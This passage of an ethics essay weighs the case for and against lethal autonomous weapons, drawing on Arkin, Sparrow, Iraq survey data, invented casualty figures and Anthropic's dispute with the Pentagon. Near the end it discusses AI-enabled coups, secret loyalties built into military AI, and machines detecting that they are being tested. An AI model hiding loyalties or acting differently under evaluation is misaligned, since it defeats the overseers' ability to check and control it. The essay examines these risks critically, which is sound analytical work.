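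Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August the California court found the designation under one of them unlawful. It held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operations beyond its usage policies. It also found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use as a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal. Both rulings concerned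 the government's powers over its suppliers and did not address whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

Neither party relied on strand A or strand B. Anthropic's objection would no longer apply if the weapons became reliable and the guardrails existed, so it is closer to Simpson and Müller's demand for a safe enough machine. Hegseth's objection is partly about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. That is a good reason for officials to make military decisions, but it doesn't show that a supplier must provide a product for a use it considers unsafe, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

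Anthropic's line against fully autonomous weapons also doesn't address much of what makes human approval nominal. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and wrote that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. If an officer used such a model to produce a list of targets and approved each one after 20 seconds, a human would still be in the loop, and the attacks would apparently fall outside Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons.

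## Would fewer deaths justify removing the human decision?

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because they weren't reliable enough, but reliability could one day become an argument for them. If machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would mean more deaths, mostly of people who had no say in the matter.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years, including in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, that robots can behave better in battle than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into a coat may fire because waiting could get him killed, but a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Designers can leave out fear and anger, so a robot won't avenge a dead comrade. Robots also don't wear out in combat as people do. Arkin cites a study from the Second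 World War which found that 98 percent of surviving soldiers suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat.

People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the view that this contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects that robots will eventually have better sensors and combine information from more sources than a person can. They could also watch the soldiers they work with and report any crimes.

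Most of these advantages don't require the machine to make the decision. Soldiers can use better sensors too, and an unarmed robot can report a massacre. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent can also wait before firing, because only the drone is in danger. The advantages specific to autonomy are that no frightened, angry or exhausted person takes part in the attack, and that the weapon can act very fast or without a radio link.

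Some soldiers draw the opposite conclusion from human failings. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His account begins after his Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Arkin worries about this kind of exhaustion, but Ramos uses the experience to argue for human judgement.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that armies might be morally required to use robots that protected civilians better than soldiers do. But he wanted them used only in narrow situations, alongside human soldiers, and didn't think they would soon be fit for fighting insurgents. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and said a human must always be responsible for its use. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation.

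In the same essay, Arkin replies to strand A. He answers the claim that war is an inherently human endeavour by saying that atrocities are too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks war is better because it is human, but it doesn't address the claim that only human participants have permission to kill.

### What soldiers in Iraq told the army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is an anonymous survey that the US Army's medical service ran in Iraq between August and October 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. Most of the figures below come from Arkin's summary. Human Rights First listed the answers about treating civilians as insurgents separately for soldiers and Marines, and the figures on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

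| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |

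About 10 percent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants. Wood (2007), in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, explains that this meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. Those who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment. The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008), which ran the next survey, also found that reports of misconduct rose with combat experience. This fits Arkin's view that fear and anger are much of the problem.

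The exact figures are less certain than they look. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) reexamined the 2006 survey and found that only 44 percent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's summary implies 55 percent. Either figure is alarming if armies rely on soldiers to report one another.

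A more serious problem for Arkin is that neither summary includes any unlawful killings. The survey shows that many soldiers held views that could make crimes more likely, and that some of them damaged property or hit people. It doesn't show how often they wrongly killed anyone, which we would need to know to compare them with machines. When the army released the results, its acting surgeon general said the troops who held these views had not acted on them. An anonymous survey can't establish that either, and a tenth of the respondents had admitted mistreating people.

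Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. In late 2007 one American division in Iraq gave its troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade, surveyed before the training, with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

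The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who have just learned the right answers may only be repeating them. Even so, the result suggests that Arkin compared future robots with soldiers who could have been better trained. A fair comparison would use soldiers who are as well trained and well led as an army can make them.

### What anyone knows about the machines

As of late 2026, apparently no one had published an error rate for autonomous weapons in combat. Armies may have figures from their own tests, but outsiders have only a few incidents and a lot of marketing to go on.

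The incidents are not encouraging. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the Ukrainian drone maker behind the 2024 test that reportedly killed Russian soldiers: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", meaning everything in the selected area. With a weapon like that, whoever chooses the area has to distinguish civilians from combatants. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, says the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had miscalculated its flight path, but thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime anyway. We don't know how many similar drones flew without killing a civilian, so we can't work out a rate from these cases.

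There is slightly more evidence about software that helps people choose targets. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American experiments with such software in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased, but the software may not have been the cause, because people still ordered the strikes and the American government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Even so, the experiments don't support the claim that AI has already made war safer for civilians.

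Good evidence that machines wrongly kill fewer people would be hard to collect. Suppose that human crews wrongly kill someone in 3 percent of strikes and machines in 1.2 percent. An army would need to investigate roughly 1,000 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. It would also have to find out who the dead were, which armies often fail to do. Tests on a range are safer, but people on a range don't hide, flee or surrender as they do in war.

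### A worked example

We can still ask what would follow if Arkin were right. In an invented example, human crews and machines each carry out 1,000 similar strikes, and both kill some people they should not have killed.

| | Human crews | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deaths | 30 | 12 |
| Deaths for which someone is culpable | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths for which nobody is culpable | 20 | 12 |

A consequentialist prefers the machines because 18 more people survive per 1,000 strikes. On this view, having no one to blame for a death matters only if it leads to further harm. If it leads to more than 18 extra deaths per 1,000 strikes, say because armies become careless, the consequentialist will prefer human crews.

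Sparrow argued against using such machines in 2007. On his view, an army may not use them if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do, and saving 18 lives doesn't change that. He would change his mind if somebody could be held responsible. The example doesn't settle whether anyone could be. If B1 requires only an answerable person, it could be met for all 12 deaths, provided that the officer who launched the machine had enough control and knowledge.

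The figures also raise a problem for the word "typically" in Sparrow's condition. Nobody is culpable for 20 of the wrongful deaths that the human crews cause, which is two-thirds of them, so a culprit is typically missing there too. The machines cause only 12 wrongful deaths for which nobody is culpable. Sparrow could reply that his condition also covers lawful killings, for which the crews can answer. But an officer who launches a machine at a particular group of enemy soldiers can also answer for killing them.

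Defenders of fair risk, such as Simpson and Müller, would ask who the 12 dead are. Suppose human crews kill 28 townspeople and 2 farmers, while the machines kill 4 townspeople and 8 farmers because they mistake irrigation pipes for guns. The total falls from 30 to 12, but the farmers' risk of death quadruples. Defenders of fair risk would therefore reject the machines until engineers fixed the fault. They would also reject them if an affordable sensor could reduce the 12 deaths to 6, since they hold that the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If the machines made everyone safer and the risk could not be reduced further, these defenders would accept them.

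All three should ask about an option missing from the table, in which the crew chooses the target and the machine blocks the attack if it detects a civilian or a surrender. If the machine caught two-thirds of the crews' mistakes, 10 people would die wrongly, fewer than with machines alone, and a person would still have made every decision to kill. But automation bias could undermine this arrangement. If crews relied on the machine to catch their mistakes and made twice as many, 20 people would die wrongly.

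Even if machines caused fewer deaths than unaided soldiers, that wouldn't be enough to show that an army must remove the human decision. Machines would also have to cause fewer deaths than the best combination of soldiers and machines. They might do so where the enemy jams radio links or missiles arrive too fast for a person to react, but this is less likely where a crew has ten minutes to watch a house.

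### Whether soldiers' average is the right standard

Sparrow's 2016 paper raises another objection to Arkin's comparison: soldiers must never attack civilians deliberately or negligently, however other soldiers behave. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Each soldier could always refrain from attacking civilians, so we can reasonably demand full compliance even though we seldom get it. According to Sparrow, we could defend sending a machine that we expect to break the rules only if the number of civilian deaths were all that mattered.

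Sparrow is right that a soldier doesn't earn permission to kill civilians by killing fewer of them than other soldiers do. But his standard concerns deliberate and negligent killing, and careful soldiers also make mistakes. In the invented example, full compliance would prevent the 10 deaths that are someone's fault. The other 20 people would still die, because their deaths are nobody's fault. Even crews who fully met Sparrow's standard would therefore kill more people wrongly than the machines do.

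A commander also chooses between imperfect forces. A general who sends a brigade into a city knows that some of its soldiers will probably commit crimes there, even if he clearly forbids them. If expecting a machine to break the rules means he may not send it, it is hard to see why he may send the brigade. Sparrow could answer that each soldier is free to obey, so the crimes will be the soldiers' own, whereas with a machine the only choice is the general's decision to send it. That difference matters when we assign blame afterwards, but it gives the people of the city little reason to prefer the brigade.

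The answer to Sparrow depends on how many of the deaths caused by humans are innocent mistakes. If someone were culpable for 25 of the 30, full compliance would leave only 5 deaths, and discipline and training would do more good than the machines. This is another reason to want the figures that the survey in Iraq didn't collect.

Sparrow also considers civilians who would choose the machines. Some writers have claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow doesn't accept this as consent, because the people are choosing only whether an army will endanger them with robots or with soldiers. He is right that this choice doesn't give the army permission to endanger them. But if the army may lawfully fight there, their preference is still good evidence of which method they think is safer,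 and the army would need a strong reason to ignore it.

### Deterrence and blame

The example treats the error rates as fixed, but they depend partly on what happens after a death. Punishing crews could deter later crimes. In the example, deterrence could prevent at most the 10 deaths for which someone is culpable. The other 20 would remain, so deterrence alone would not make crews safer than the machines.

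Deterrence matters more for the people who build, test and launch the machines. If none of them ever faces consequences for a mistake, they may become careless, and the number of people the machines wrongfully kill could rise from 12 to more than 30. Even a pure consequentialist therefore has a reason to hold people to account for the policy.

Voters may provide some of this pressure. In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh reported a survey experiment on whom people hold responsible when attacks fail or kill civilians. Participants still blamed political and military leaders when the weapons were autonomous, and they also held the weapons' designers and programmers responsible.

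This result counts against the fear that a leader could escape all blame by blaming a machine. But it is easier to blame someone in a survey than to remove them from office, and voters can't blame anyone for deaths they never hear about. It also doesn't close a responsibility gap, because people may blame a minister who had every reason to trust the weapon.

### Whether wars would become easier to start

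A weapon that makes each strike safer could still lead to more deaths if it led to more strikes. With the invented figures, machines would wrongly kill 30 people in 2,500 strikes, as many as human crews do in 1,000. If having machines led a government to carry out more than two and a half times as many strikes, they would wrongly kill more people than human crews would have.

The gain disappears much sooner if we count everyone killed. Suppose each strike also lawfully kills two enemy soldiers. The human crews then kill 2,030 people in 1,000 strikes, and the machines kill 2,012. Nine extra strikes by the machines would cancel the difference. A consequentialist would also count any lives those strikes saved, but the total depends far more on how much fighting there is than on how accurate the weapons are.

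Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, examine the claim that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. Critics argue that the weapons will make war more tempting to leaders by lowering its cost. They also argue that leaders will win over a reluctant public more easily because fewer of their own soldiers will die, and so will go to war before they have tried everything else.

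Blanchard and Taddeo think that neither the proportionality objection nor the last-resort objection from *jus ad bellum* works. On proportionality, nobody can reliably calculate how one war will affect the length and severity of later wars. Critics also confuse precision, which is a property of a weapon, with proportionality, which depends on a war's purpose and the harm it does. And new weapons change what war is, so we can't just compare the number of wars before and after. On last resort, a leader who goes to war before trying other means acts unjustly whatever weapons are available, and the fault is the leader's.

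This argument is right about where the fault lies, but that matters less to someone counting deaths, because an unnecessary war kills people whether we blame the weapon or the minister who found it convenient. Blanchard and Taddeo themselves accept that the critics' fears may come true. The difficulty of predicting wars is also a problem for Arkin's side, because nobody can say that autonomous weapons will save lives overall without estimating how often governments will use them.

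NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo shows why it is reasonable to fear that robotic weapons may make war more likely. Blanchard and Taddeo note that Walzer thought the high-altitude bombing put too much of the risk on civilians, and that another critic argued the war was not a last resort. But people flew those aircraft, and Sparrow, who shares this fear, points out that the objection also applies to remotely piloted drones. Compared with such drones, autonomous weapons might make a long campaign cheaper, since fewer people would need to watch the screens.

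Autonomous weapons could also make war less likely, since a small country that could defend itself with cheap ones might discourage a larger neighbour from invading. So the risk that these weapons make war easier is a serious reason to control who gets them and what they may do with them, but it only weakly supports the rule that a person must choose each target.

### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and a ruler who wants to seize power or massacre his opponents has to consider that they might. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. They also warn that someone could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that seemed to serve the state.

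Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, raises the same concern. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power this way, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

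An error rate for strikes doesn't include this danger. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that replacing most of an army with obedient machines added a one in 1,000 chance each year that a ruler would use them to kill 100,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. Machines that saved 18 lives in every 1,000 strikes would have to carry out more than 5,500 strikes a year to offset those deaths. Nobody knows the real probability, but even a small one could matter more than the weapons' accuracy.

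However, this check depends on how many people a ruler needs, not on whether a person approves each target. If one loyal officer approves 1,000 attacks a day, a person has made every decision, but the ruler needs only that officer. An autonomous drone that needs a launch crew and an independent commander gives more people the chance to refuse. An army worried about this danger should pay at least as much attention to how many people it has replaced as to what the remaining ones do.

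Machines that refuse unlawful orders might preserve part of the check. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to take part in coups, but Arkin's list of objections to his own project includes the army's likely reluctance to let robots refuse orders. Such a machine might refuse more consistently than soldiers, who have often obeyed criminal orders. But someone has to decide which orders the machine treats as unlawful, and a ruler who controls that person may control the refusals too. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so it may not govern a model made specially for an army. And an army can't easily test whether a machine would refuse in a real coup, since the machine may detect that it is being tested.

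### Killing without anger

Arkin treats strong emotion as a main cause of atrocities. In *Crimes of dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing in history was systematic, and that its organisers did not need rage because they had turned killing into a procedure. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would reproduce this danger and sometimes make it worse, partly by encouraging armies to place less value on the people they target.

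Arkin's own paper gives them some support. It lists revenge and recklessness among the reasons people kill civilians in war, but also punishing a population, gaining a strategic advantage and getting rid of people who might fight later. A government can pursue the last three calmly. Replacing angry soldiers with robots wouldn't change those aims, and the robots would feel no reluctance about carrying them out.

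Any error rate is also limited because it depends on which targets are permitted. An army counts an attack as an error when the weapon hits anything else. If a government declared every man in a district a permitted target, a machine that killed only those men would have a perfect record. Arkin would say that his robots are supposed to have the laws of war built in, so they wouldn't carry out such an order. But this protects the men only if the government can't change the program.

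The history that Renic and Schwarz describe also counts against relying on human beings, since human beings carried out those killings and most of them did not refuse. The American soldiers who murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968 were fully capable of mercy. So was Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. An army of well-programmed machines might have prevented the massacre, but if the programming had been bad, no one like Thompson would have been there to intervene.
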